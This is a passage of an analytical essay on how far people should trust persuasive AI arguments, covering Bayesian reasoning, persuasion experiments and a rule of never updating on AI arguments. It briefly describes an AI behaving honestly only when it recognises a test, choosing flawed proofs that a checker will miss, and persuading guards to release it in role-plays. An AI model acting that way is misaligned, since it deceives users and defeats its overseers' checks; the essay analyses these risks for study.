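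However, AI models sometimes recognise tests, and a dishonest system that recognised one would behave well. If staged situations fooled a dishonest system one time in a hundred, and it lied whenever they did, 300 clean results would raise the user's confidence that the system is honest from 90 to about 99.5 percent, as in the earlier calculation. If a dishonest system lied only when it was certain that the stakes were real, the same 300 results would leave the user's confidence at 90 percent.

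## How much it counts that an AI's argument is convincing

A reader who can follow an AI system's whole argument can judge it on its merits, even if they doubt the system's honesty or doubt that its record covers the subject. For other readers, how much being convinced should count depends on how often a false argument would have convinced them too.

### When the argument replaces the speaker

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) makes the best-known case for judging the argument alone. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, each make a surprising statement about rocks. Knowing only this, a listener called Arthur gives Barry's statement a 90 percent chance of being true and Charles's 10 percent. Both then present full technical arguments, which are equally good and have references that check out. Barry's reputation should now give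 him a minor advantage at best.

The reason is that true statements tend to have good arguments behind them, and good arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's belief is evidence because it suggests that such arguments exist, so someone who already has the arguments learns little more from the belief. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and usually leaves the pavement slippery. If all we know is that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9 percent. If we know the sprinkler is running, the chance is 90 percent, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. The sprinkler "screens off" the night from the pavement, and an argument does the same to authority:

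P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

Yudkowsky assumes that Arthur knows enough to understand the technical arguments, and says that otherwise they are "just impressive noises". He also grants that authority never becomes completely irrelevant, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument omits, and because it can take thirty years of experience to judge how strong a step in the argument is.

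A listener who can't follow an argument has only an impression of how good it is, and the equation doesn't hold for impressions. Suppose an expert endorses 95 percent of true statements and 5 percent of false ones, while a layperson finds the argument convincing for 60 percent of true statements and 20 percent of false ones. The layperson learns more from the expert's opinion than from the argument. Starting from even odds, being convinced by the argument raises the layperson's probability that the statement is true to 75 percent, while learning that the expert endorses it would raise it to 95 percent. Together they raise it to 98 percent, provided the two people make their mistakes independently.

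A mathematician who has verified every step of the proof in claim (a) can therefore disregard the system's 40 percent record on hard problems, but a user who has only read the proof and found it compelling still needs to consider that record.

### When false arguments convince too

The blogger Scott Alexander describes the opposite case in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), a repost of an older essay. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't understand how he had ever believed the book. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him just as thoroughly, and this continued for several more rounds.

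Alexander escaped by reading other unorthodox authors. Each seemed to have proved his theory, but the theories contradicted one another. For example, Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and he decided to defer to professors of archaeology instead of weighing the arguments himself.

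In a parenthesis he gives the Bayesian reason. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, being convinced is no evidence either way, and one should keep the probability one started with. The quantity that matters is

likelihood ratio of being convinced = P(convinced if true) / P(convinced if false)

The table compares an ordinary writer with a very strong persuader, using invented figures.

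| | Ordinary writer | Very strong persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of convincing the reader if the claim is true | 60% | 95% |
| Chance of convincing the reader if the claim is false | 20% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio of being convinced | 3 | 1.06 |
| Probability of a 50% claim after being convinced | 75% | 51% |
| Probability of a 1% claim after being convinced | 3% | 1.1% |
| Likelihood ratio of staying unconvinced | 0.5 | 0.5 |

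The strong persuader convinces the reader far more often, but being convinced by it is almost no evidence that its claim is true. About 20 independent convincing arguments from it would provide as much evidence as one from the ordinary writer. Arguments from one system to one reader are seldom independent, because the same blind spot in the reader can explain why they all succeeded.

In the last row, a reader who stays unconvinced has equally good reason for doubt in both cases, since the probability of a claim that started at 50 percent falls to 33 percent. But the strong persuader fails to convince only 5 to 10 percent of the time, so its readers rarely get this evidence.

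Alexander's experience with rival theories also helps estimate P(convinced if false), the bottom of the ratio. If five mutually exclusive theories all convinced him, at least four of them were false. A user could run the same experiment by asking an AI system for its best case for each of several incompatible conclusions. If every case is compelling when read alone, P(convinced if false) must be high. The experiment is less informative if the system favours one conclusion, because it could deliberately argue badly for the others.

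The ratio measures only what the argument adds once the system has taken a side. Which side it took is separate evidence. Suppose a very strong persuader argues for 95 percent of the true statements people ask it about and 5 percent of the false ones. The fact that it argues for a claim then has a likelihood ratio of 19, and being convinced raises this only to 20. If the system instead argues for whichever side a customer requests, its choice of side has a ratio of 1, and being convinced raises this only to 1.06. So great persuasive skill doesn't by itself make a system's claims less credible, but it does remove one way for the user to check the system. That matters most for claims like (c), a moral conclusion for which there is no agreed record to use instead.

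Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, but makes an exception for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks it would be disastrous for most people to act on every argument they can't answer, since any politician or swindler could talk them into anything. He suspects that some clever engineers become terrorists because they have never before been fooled by an argument too advanced for them to judge. He also admits that people who never learn this caution, though more likely to become cranks, are the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

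Part of what he recommends goes further than his Bayesian remark allows. He says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that a revisionist historian was right. By his own reasoning he should keep the probability he started with, which is seldom zero. A user who gave claim (c) a 1 percent chance before reading a brilliant argument for it should still give it 1 percent afterwards, and for a grave wrong that may be enough to justify some inexpensive investigation. (Whether to refuse all such arguments in advance is a further question.)

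### Whether persuasive AI weakens every argument

Alexander's problem was confined to a few subjects. Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, argues that AI could make it general. With the connecting step written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Within our lifetimes, AI will become far more persuasive than people.
2. Technical problems in training make it plausible that these systems won't be reliably truthful.
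3. The systems will be widely available, so highly persuasive AI-generated arguments will be common.
4. When such arguments are common, finding an argument convincing is no longer a good reason to believe its conclusion.
5. People therefore lose their warrant, or justification, for beliefs they form through argument.

Deller describes the result as pervasive undercutting defeat. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that one's evidence does not bear on the conclusion. Suppose a wall looks red, and you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it. The wall would look red under the lamp whatever its colour, so the lamp undercuts your evidence without giving you a reason to think the wall is white. A photograph of the wall looking white in daylight would be a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false. In terms of likelihood ratios, an undercutting defeater moves the ratio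 of the old evidence toward 1, and a rebutting defeater is new evidence with a ratio below 1.

The first premise looks stronger than it did recently. In *Sophistry on steroids*, McKenna (2025) summarised the research as showing that AI was roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts, and thought that some worries about it might be overblown. In experiments in 2026, AI was clearly more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations, but not by enough to count as "far more persuasive". The second premise is only a claim about what is plausible, but that is probably enough, because a reader who can't rule out that a source is untruthful has to allow for that possibility.

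The argument could fail at the fourth step, which holds only to the extent that readers can't tell which arguments come from untruthful persuaders. Even then, the damage depends on how common those arguments are. Suppose a reader can't tell apart the two sources in the table above.

| Share of arguments from very strong persuaders | Likelihood ratio of being convinced | Probability of a 50% claim after being convinced |
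|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 75% |
| 10% | 2.4 | 70% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 52% |

Being convinced by an argument gradually becomes weaker evidence for its conclusion as strong persuaders become more common, but it keeps most of its value while they are rare. This evidence would be defeated in most cases only if strong persuaders supplied most of the arguments people meet and readers couldn't use an argument's origin to tell which ones those were. A reader who knows that a particular colleague wrote something without AI assistance can still use the first row.

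Beliefs formed before such systems existed are in that row too. If a book convinced someone of a theory in 1995, no AI system wrote it, and the arrival of persuasive AI doesn't change how well the book's arguments tracked the truth. Experiments with AI could still cast doubt on the old belief, because they also test how well people judge arguments. If people turn out to be bad at telling true claims from false ones when a machine makes them, they were probably bad at it when the author was human, and 20 percent was too low a figure all along. That problem would predate AI, and Velikovsky's readers could have discovered it without AI experiments.

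Old beliefs would also become harder to correct. At present, a person who hears a convincing objection to a belief has a reason to reconsider it. Once convincing objections to everything are freely available, hearing one would give little reason to reconsider. The belief would keep whatever support it already had, and the person would lose one of the main ways to find out if it is wrong.

By Deller's own reasoning, a reader in a world full of persuasive AI has little reason to accept Deller's argument just because it is convincing. This doesn't refute the argument, because people can support its premises with measurements that don't depend on how convincing the premises sound.

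Deller also expects persuasive AI to intensify motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to believe what they already want to believe. Someone who asks a system for the strongest argument for a conclusion they like will get a convincing one whether or not the conclusion is true. Both probabilities in the ratio are then close to 1, so the argument's persuasiveness is almost no evidence for the conclusion.

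### Whether falsehood persuades as well as truth

The most direct test comes from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 percent took part, which left room for their belief to rise or fall. Each then had a text conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

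| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate and truthful arguments | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the model pushed people toward the theories about as effectively as away from them. Although some conspiracy theories are true, most of these had little evidence behind them, such as the theory that 9/11 was an inside job. If arguing against them counts as the true side, then participants whose opinions shifted by an average amount could not tell from that shift which side they had heard. Judging by the quality of the arguments would have favored the false side. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, at 4.11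 out of 5 against 3.84, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. Costello and colleagues suggest this is partly because people had picked theories they half believed, so the model was also contradicting them when it argued against a theory.

Very large shifts were more informative. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8 percent of those who heard the case for it. A shift that large therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of the side that caused it. The researchers found this pattern by exploring the data afterwards, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

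The third experiment shows that the ratio isn't fixed. Instructing the model to argue truthfully cut the effect of the false side by more than half and left the true side about as strong as before. In about 15 percent of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't really do so. The researchers read a sample of these and often found that the model started on the theory's side, then argued against it as it brought in accurate facts. Even when the model did argue for the theory, it was much less effective than without the instruction.

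But the model could still mislead people with true statements, by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context. In the quarter of pro-theory conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 8 to 13 points, depending on the experiment. Checking each fact would not have protected those participants. The instruction also helps only if the model knows which claims are accurate, as GPT-4o evidently did for much-discussed conspiracy theories. A model may not know this for claims about an open mathematical problem or a disputed moral question.

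Participants who had heard the false side then had a second conversation, in which they learned that the AI had misled them and another copy of the model corrected its claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Costello and colleagues find this encouraging because the false beliefs were easy to reverse. The result also looks a little like Alexander's experience with Velikovsky, in which whoever had spoken last seemed right. The experiment didn't include a third conversation in which the model argued for the theory again, so it can't distinguish between the two readings.

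*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of their June paper, is the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The AI systems moved people about 13 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. Members of the public moved them 4.7 points further, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3.

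The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They scored 9.7 points afterwards, which was not clearly better than before.

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive they were, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent.

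Listeners could barely tell false claims from true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly correlated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. These are only correlations, since nobody randomly assigned persuaders to lie, and a policy proposal isn't true or false in the way a conspiracy theory is. Still, the results agree with the first two conspiracy experiments, which also concern people's ability to notice during a conversation that something is false.

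Some of the same researchers earlier ran three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. If developers' efforts to raise persuasiveness also lower accuracy, the likelihood ratio is lower than it would be if true and false claims were equally persuasive, and a reader who notices that a system is unusually compelling has a small reason to trust its facts less.

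Tom Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* draws a more cheerful conclusion from this research, that if facts move people, then people are more reasonable than their critics think. He points out that the models in one study most often used politeness and evidence, and that in another the most effective strategy was to provide facts and arguments, while clever psychological techniques did less. This is a fair inference about people's willingness to listen to evidence. But the later results suggest that people respond to the amount of apparent evidence, and in a fast conversation they can't check whether it is real.

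People notice some kinds of fault more readily than others. In an online experiment, 589 people judged news headlines. Deceptive AI-written explanations persuaded them more than honest ones did, but they gave less credence to logically invalid explanations. A persuader who reasons validly from a false factual premise should therefore do better, and readers can't find that kind of error by thinking harder.

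The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If someone can wait before acting on an argument, it will probably lose most of its influence on them. Waiting also weakens the effect of true arguments, so it protects against rash decisions without helping anyone pick out the truth.

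### Whether labels and warnings help

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested, on 1,601 Americans, whether people discount an argument when they are told it came from an AI system. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same AI-written message supporting it. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some got no label. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made no significant difference compared with either the human label or no label, although 94.6 percent of the people who saw it believed it.

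The researchers chose obscure policies, such as research on geoengineering, because people rarely hold firm views on them. The data are from July 2024, when people had less experience with AI than they have now. The label also described the model as an expert, which could have offset some distrust.

A specific reason to distrust the AI has more effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the view held by most academic economists. Among participants who received no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. Others first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other side of politics, and saw a picture of its maker's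 chief executive with a politician from the opposing party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28 percent less. The warning also reduced the share who abandoned the misconception altogether from 34.4 to 22.1 percent.

People who had read the warning stayed interested, and they wrote more and argued back more. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026), a study of debates with language models, similarly found that people were more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected that AI was involved.

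A warning can make people harder to persuade without improving their judgment. In the ChatGPT experiment, the model argued for the economists' view, so the warning mostly preserved misconceptions. The model didn't argue for a falsehood in any group, so we can't say whether the warning would have reduced false persuasion by more. If a warning cuts the chance of being convinced by 28 percent for true and false claims alike, the very strong persuader succeeds with 68 percent of true claims and 65 percent of false ones, and the likelihood ratio is still 1.06. Readers change their minds less often, but when they do, they have no better reason than before. A warning improves the ratio only if it leads people to look for faults that arguments for false claims have and arguments for true claims lack.

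### How much this applies to experts

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who gave their opinions after a few minutes' conversation. A specialist examining a technical argument has more knowledge, more time and a reason to care about being right. The experiments only hint at how much this helps. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew relatively more. The difference is small, but few of the better-informed participants can have been specialists.

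The result on speed is more encouraging, because much of the AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write at a human pace, and an expert reading a paper sets their own pace. The slower AI also made fewer claims, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a reader has unlimited time to examine all 37 claims. But it does suggest that volume was part of what overwhelmed the participants, and a patient reader can deal with that.

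More importantly, an expert can often check an argument instead of relying on an impression of it. Suppose a mathematician who works through a flawed proof finds the flaw 90 percent of the time, and never sees a flaw in a valid one. Finding no flaw then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.1, or 10, compared with 1.06 for merely being persuaded. If a second, equally reliable mathematician who makes independent mistakes also finds no flaw, the ratio rises to 100.

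This calculation treats the flaw as an accident, which is reasonable for most human authors. It fails if a system selects arguments for their ability to get past the checker. Suppose a system can write 20 flawed proofs, predict which flaws this mathematician would miss, and submit one of those. If she has an independent 10 percent chance of missing each flaw, the chance that she would miss at least one is 88 percent. Her finding nothing wrong then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.88, or about 1.1, so the selection has removed nearly all of its value as evidence, even though her skill hasn't changed. Training that rewards approval can select in this way without any intention to deceive. A program that verifies a formal proof is much harder to get past because it has no tastes or habits to exploit, although it could still have a bug.

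None of the persuasion experiments tested anything like this, so they don't show whether AI systems can do it to experts. If they can, the harm would extend beyond the individual expert. Intellectual progress depends partly on specialists taking strange new ideas seriously when the arguments convince them, which is reasonable because their being convinced is fairly good evidence. Specialists who learned that an AI system could convince them of anything in their own field would have reason to become as stubborn as Alexander is about the Bronze Age. Human expertise would still matter even if the system knew more than any specialist, though some people argue that it wouldn't. Someone would have to decide whether to believe the system, and a specialist could still check individual steps of its argument.

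That ability varies considerably between fields. A moral philosopher can check whether the conclusion of the argument for claim (c) follows from its premises, but usually has to judge whether the premises are true by how plausible they seem after careful thought. A skilled persuader can affect how plausible a premise seems through the choice and order of examples. The philosopher's expert judgment of the premises is therefore itself an impression, and nobody has measured how often an AI system could produce the same impression for a false premise.

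## The rule of never updating on an AI's arguments

If an AI system can make a false premise seem plausible even to a specialist, a user might adopt a never-update rule, deciding in advance that nothing the system argues will change their mind. The rule is appealing partly because the user doesn't have to judge each argument correctly, and a strong persuader could mislead them when they try. How well the rule protects them depends on what they refuse to do and which claims they apply it to.

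### What the rule forbids

In terms of probability, the rule requires that for every claim and every argument from an AI system,

probability after the argument = probability before the argument

The rule gives every argument from an AI system a likelihood ratio of 1. It forbids becoming more confident in a claim because an AI system argued for it, and also becoming more doubtful. A system that knew someone responded with doubt could make them doubt a true claim by arguing for it.

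People who talk about ignoring an AI's arguments may mean different things:

- Refusing to read: the user never looks at the argument.
- Refusing to believe: the user reads it but keeps the probability they had before.
- Refusing to act: the user may change their mind, but does nothing on the strength of the argument.

Strictly, the never-update rule means refusing to believe an AI's argument, and refusing to read the argument is one way to ensure that. A user who doesn't read the argument for claim (c), about a grave moral wrong, also misses any facts in it that they could have checked. A user who reads it but keeps their old probability may still have reason to investigate. A user who refuses only to act on it could become convinced that the practice is wrong and still do nothing about it.

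People can control what they read or do more easily than what they believe. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, warning participants that ChatGPT was biased removed only part of ChatGPT's influence on them. The participants had not resolved to ignore ChatGPT, but the result suggests that distrust alone gives limited protection to someone who keeps reading.

The rule can also cover all claims or only some. Suppose the system supplies the proof in claim (a) as Lean code, and a proof-checking program accepts it. Under the unrestricted rule, the user would have to give the theorem the same probability as before. Most people would reply that they are relying on the checker, not the system. That is reasonable, but it is an exception to the rule, and somebody has to decide which other checks qualify. For example, if the system points to a public document and the user reads it, it isn't obvious whether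 the user has updated on the system's argument.

A user could ignore every argument and still believe the system's conclusions because of its track record. This follows the wording of the rule but gives no protection against a dishonest system. The rule would have to cover bare assertions too, and then the user would lose the benefit of the track record.

No philosopher or AI researcher seems to have defended the unrestricted rule in print. Scott Alexander refuses to believe certain arguments, but only in fields such as ancient history where he knows he is gullible. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* comes closest to a general case for refusal, but it ends with proposals for research, education and policy. Wei Dai writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it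 reaches answers, and that this may take decades. He thinks this problem or another like it will probably remain unsolved without a long pause in AI development. A pause would delay the arguments until people could judge them, whereas the never-update rule applies once the arguments have arrived.

Other writers think people should listen to AI systems. Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, propose a principle of "epistemic heed", under which people use their own reason as much as possible while heeding a superintelligent system's output whenever possible. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) is furthest from the never-update rule, arguing in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions and revise their own values in response to moral arguments. But the handoff would depend on conditions that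 include strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, good results on lower-stakes work such as running a company, and a period in which people make the most important decisions in consultation with AI.

### The case for refusing

The case for the rule rests on four premises:

1. On many subjects, people can't tell a very capable system's good arguments from its bad ones.
2. The system chooses what to argue for and which evidence to show.
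3. Nobody can undo some of the actions it might recommend.
4. A listener who decides during the conversation whether to trust the system makes that decision under its influence.
5. People should therefore decide in advance to let none of its arguments change their beliefs.

The first premise is well supported for quick text conversations on subjects that people can't check as they go. In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) describes the evidence that AI out-persuades expert humans as definitive. But the premise is false for a proof that a computer can verify, and only partly true for an expert with time to check each step. People who can't judge an argument at all may still have a useful record of how often the system's conclusions on that subject were right.

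The second premise is true of every advocate, human or not. The economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) give an example in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*. Someone who knows how all ten voters in an election will vote tells you that three particular voters support candidate A. If a friend mentions this in casual conversation, it is good news for A. But it is weak evidence if the speaker wants you to believe that A will win, because they could have looked for three supporters to mention.

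Suppose each voter is equally likely to support either candidate. A then has a 38 percent chance of getting at least six votes. If a friend picks three voters at random and all three support A, the chance rises to 77 percent. If an advocate searches for three supporters and finds them, it rises only to 40 percent, because such a search would succeed about 95 percent of the time. The evidence loses nearly all its value only because the advocate can choose which voters to mention. If the listener chose the three voters instead and all three supported A, the chance would again be 77 percent.

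The third premise is a good reason to be cautious about particular actions, but a weaker reason to keep beliefs fixed, because a changed belief does no irreversible harm until someone acts on it. Inaction can also do irreversible harm. If the practice in claim (c) is a grave wrong, it will cause harm that nobody can undo for as long as people refuse to consider the argument.

Only the fourth premise favours deciding in advance. From 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in several text-chat role-plays and reported persuading some of its human guards to release it. He never published the transcripts, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded the guards or whether it would work on anyone else. The premise is plausible without this evidence, since people often make resolutions because they expect to judge badly later.

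A user still has to apply the rule during the conversation, when a system could insist that it is only reporting a fact or that the rule was never meant for this emergency. The more exceptions a rule has, the more chances a system has to make such arguments, which is the best reason to prefer total refusal to a careful list of exceptions. Refusing to read what the system writes removes nearly all of these chances.

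The four premises are therefore good reasons to decide in advance not to take irreversible actions on the basis of arguments that nobody can check. They don't show that people should reject a verified proof, or ignore a forecast from a system with a good record on similar forecasts.

### When listening pays

The choice depends on how often the arguments are right and what mistakes cost. Compare a listener who acts on every AI argument that convinces them with someone who ignores them all. Let q be the share of the system's arguments that have true conclusions, a the chance that such an argument convinces the listener, and b the chance that an argument for a false conclusion does. Acting on a true conclusion gains G, and acting on a false one loses L. Listening does better than ignoring everything if

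q × a × G > (1 − q) × b × L

A very strong persuader that is usually right might have q = 0.9, a = 0.95 and b = 0.9. With G set at 1, the left side is 0.855. If L is 5, the right side is 0.45, so listening gains an average of 0.405 per argument. If L is 100, the right side is 9, and listening loses an average of 8.145. The two sides are equal when L is 9.5.

Dividing both sides by the right-hand factors other than L gives another form of the same condition, which is easier to interpret:

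L / G < (q / (1 − q)) × (a / b)

By Bayes' rule, the right side is the odds that a conclusion is true after a convincing argument. Here they are 9 × 1.06, or about 9.5 to 1. Acting is worthwhile if these odds exceed the ratio of possible loss to possible gain.

For comparison, the table includes the ordinary writer from the earlier comparison of persuaders (a = 0.6, b = 0.2), who is also right 90 percent of the time, and a user who acts on every conclusion from such a source without reading any arguments. Ignoring everything would score 0 in each row.

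| Loss from a mistake | Act when the strong persuader convinces | Act when the ordinary writer convinces | Act on every conclusion, unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.405 | +0.440 | +0.400 |
| 20 | −0.945 | +0.140 | −1.100 |
| 100 | −8.145 | −1.460 | −9.100 |

When the loss is 5, reading the strong persuader's arguments adds almost nothing, because a user who acted on its conclusions without reading the arguments would do nearly as well. The benefit comes from the persuader being right nine times out of ten. When the loss is 20, the ordinary writer's arguments are worth reading because they help the user avoid most of the false conclusions.

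The result also depends heavily on q, the share of the AI's conclusions that are true. With a loss of 100, acting on the strong persuader's arguments is worthwhile only if q is at least 99 percent. If a mathematician's check raises the likelihood ratio to 10, about 91 percent is enough. For claim (c), a user who thinks 1 in 100 such conclusions is true should act on a convincing argument only if the possible loss is at most about 1 percent of the possible gain.

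Leaving part of the benefit out of G overstates the case for refusal. If ignoring a true warning would lose 100, then acting on it makes G 100 instead of 1. With the original figures and L still at 100, the left side of the first condition is 85.5 and the right side is 9, so listening is much better. The result depends on the ratio of G to L, so a very large possible loss doesn't by itself justify ignoring the system.

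### Why free evidence shouldn't hurt

The losses in the table are puzzling because a theorem implies that a rational person can't expect to lose by listening. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already reached the result in an unpublished note, and the philosopher Janina Hosiasson had anticipated it in 1931.

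The proof compares two people facing the same choice. One picks the action with the best average result given what they know now. The other looks at the evidence first, then picks the best action given what it shows. The second person could ignore the evidence and choose as the first did, so on average they do at least as well. They do better if some possible piece of evidence would lead them to a better action.

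Suppose a listener knows all the figures in the table and a mistake costs them 20. The odds that a conclusion is true start at 9 to 1, which is too low to justify acting. If the ordinary writer convinces them, the odds rise to 27 to 1 and they act. If not, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1 and they do nothing. Listening to the ordinary writer in this way gains them 0.14 on average. If the strong persuader convinces them, the odds rise only to 9.5 to 1, so they still do nothing. Listening to the strong persuader therefore neither helps nor harms them, and the same is true when a mistake costs 100.

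So only someone who acts whenever they feel convinced suffers the loss of 8.145. The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that Good's theorem assumes the person is certain that they will update correctly on what they learn and then choose the best action. His counterexample is a prisoner who believes that his captor is about to put a "mindworm" in his brain. The worm will make him update as though the experiment had gone the opposite way. He has good reason to avoid the experiment, even though it is free.

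A very strong persuader could have a milder effect of the same kind. Suppose its arguments have a likelihood ratio of 1.06 but feel so compelling that the listener treats the ratio as 20. The odds then seem to rise from 9:1 to 180:1, and the listener acts even though a mistake would mean a loss of 100. The theorem applies only to listeners who know how easily false arguments convince them and allow for it, so intending to be careful is not enough.

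Evidence can also fail to be "free" even when there is no fee, because reading it takes time. The theorem further assumes that looking at the evidence doesn't affect whatever determines which action is best. But a system may have more reason to prepare a misleading argument for a user it knows will listen than for one who never listens. A known policy of refusal can therefore prevent some attempts at manipulation, and this benefit is not included in the theorem.

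Philosophers disagree about how far Good's theorem extends. Graves showed in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989) that it still holds when people are uncertain about the evidence itself. Wheeler describes the traditional view that every apparent exception involves a hidden downside to learning. Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* and looks for the fault in the proof's assumptions.

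Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. Someone who can only say that a claim is between 1 and 20 percent likely has imprecise beliefs, and few users could honestly be more exact about claim (c). Such people lose the guarantee that looking at evidence can't make them worse off in expectation, but this gives them no general reason to avoid it.

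### The dogmatism paradox

A different defence of ignoring arguments starts from knowledge. The American philosopher Saul Kripke presented it as a paradox in a 1972 lecture. Applied to a user who knows that astronauts landed on the Moon, it runs:

1. The user knows that astronauts landed on the Moon.
2. If they did, any evidence that they didn't is misleading.
3. So the user knows that any such evidence is misleading.
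4. People may ignore evidence that they know to be misleading.
5. So the user may ignore all evidence against the landings, whatever it turns out to be.

Each step looks acceptable, but the conclusion would let anyone who knows something dismiss every future objection to it unheard. Another American philosopher, Gilbert Harman, published the best-known reply in his book *Thought* (1973), arguing that new evidence can destroy knowledge even when the evidence is misleading. Before any objection arrives, the user knows that objections to the landings are misleading. Once a serious one arrives, the user may no longer know that the landings happened, and so may no longer know that the objection is misleading. If so, the user is no longer entitled to ignore it.

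Harman explains why someone who has met strong contrary evidence can't dismiss it by pointing to what they used to know. His reply works less well against a version Kripke also considered, in which a person resolves in advance to avoid such evidence. The user knows now that the landings happened and doesn't want to lose a true belief, so they decide never to read arguments against it. They are following the never-update rule by refusing to read, but only for things they know.

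This resolution is much less attractive if the user thinks in probabilities. Suppose the user is 99.9 percent sure the landings were real. A convincing argument with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 raises the chance that they were faked from 0.1 percent to 0.106 percent. Only evidence almost a thousand times more probable if the landings were faked than if they were real would bring the user to even odds. Ordinary updating protects a well-supported belief from weak arguments but still allows strong evidence to correct it. The resolution helps only if the user expects to misjudge the evidence badly, as Skyrms' prisoner does.

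People who are wrong can also make the same resolution, and the five steps will seem as sound to them as to someone who really knows. A user who rejects claim (c) in advance because they think they know the practice is harmless relies on the very judgment in dispute.

### Selective acceptance against total refusal

A listener who distrusts their own judgment can set conditions in advance for saying yes, instead of refusing everything. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) studied which conditions work best against a speaker who wants a yes regardless of the truth and can lie without penalty. In their model, the listener can check only one of two relevant facts.

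One of their examples can describe a worker applying for a job. The worker's performance in each of two earlier jobs is scored from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The employer wants to hire the worker if the two scores add up to at least 1, but has time to question only one former employer.

| Rule | Share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 1/2 |
| Check the first job, hire if it is at least 1/2 | 1/4 |
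| Let the worker choose the job, hire if it is at least 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Let the worker choose the job, hire if it is at least 2/3 | 1/6 |

The worker will choose the better of the two jobs, so a score of one half no longer means much and the employer has to demand a higher one. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no rule has an error rate below 1/6. Even though every applicant wants the job and may lie, an employer using the best rule makes a third as many mistakes as under total refusal.

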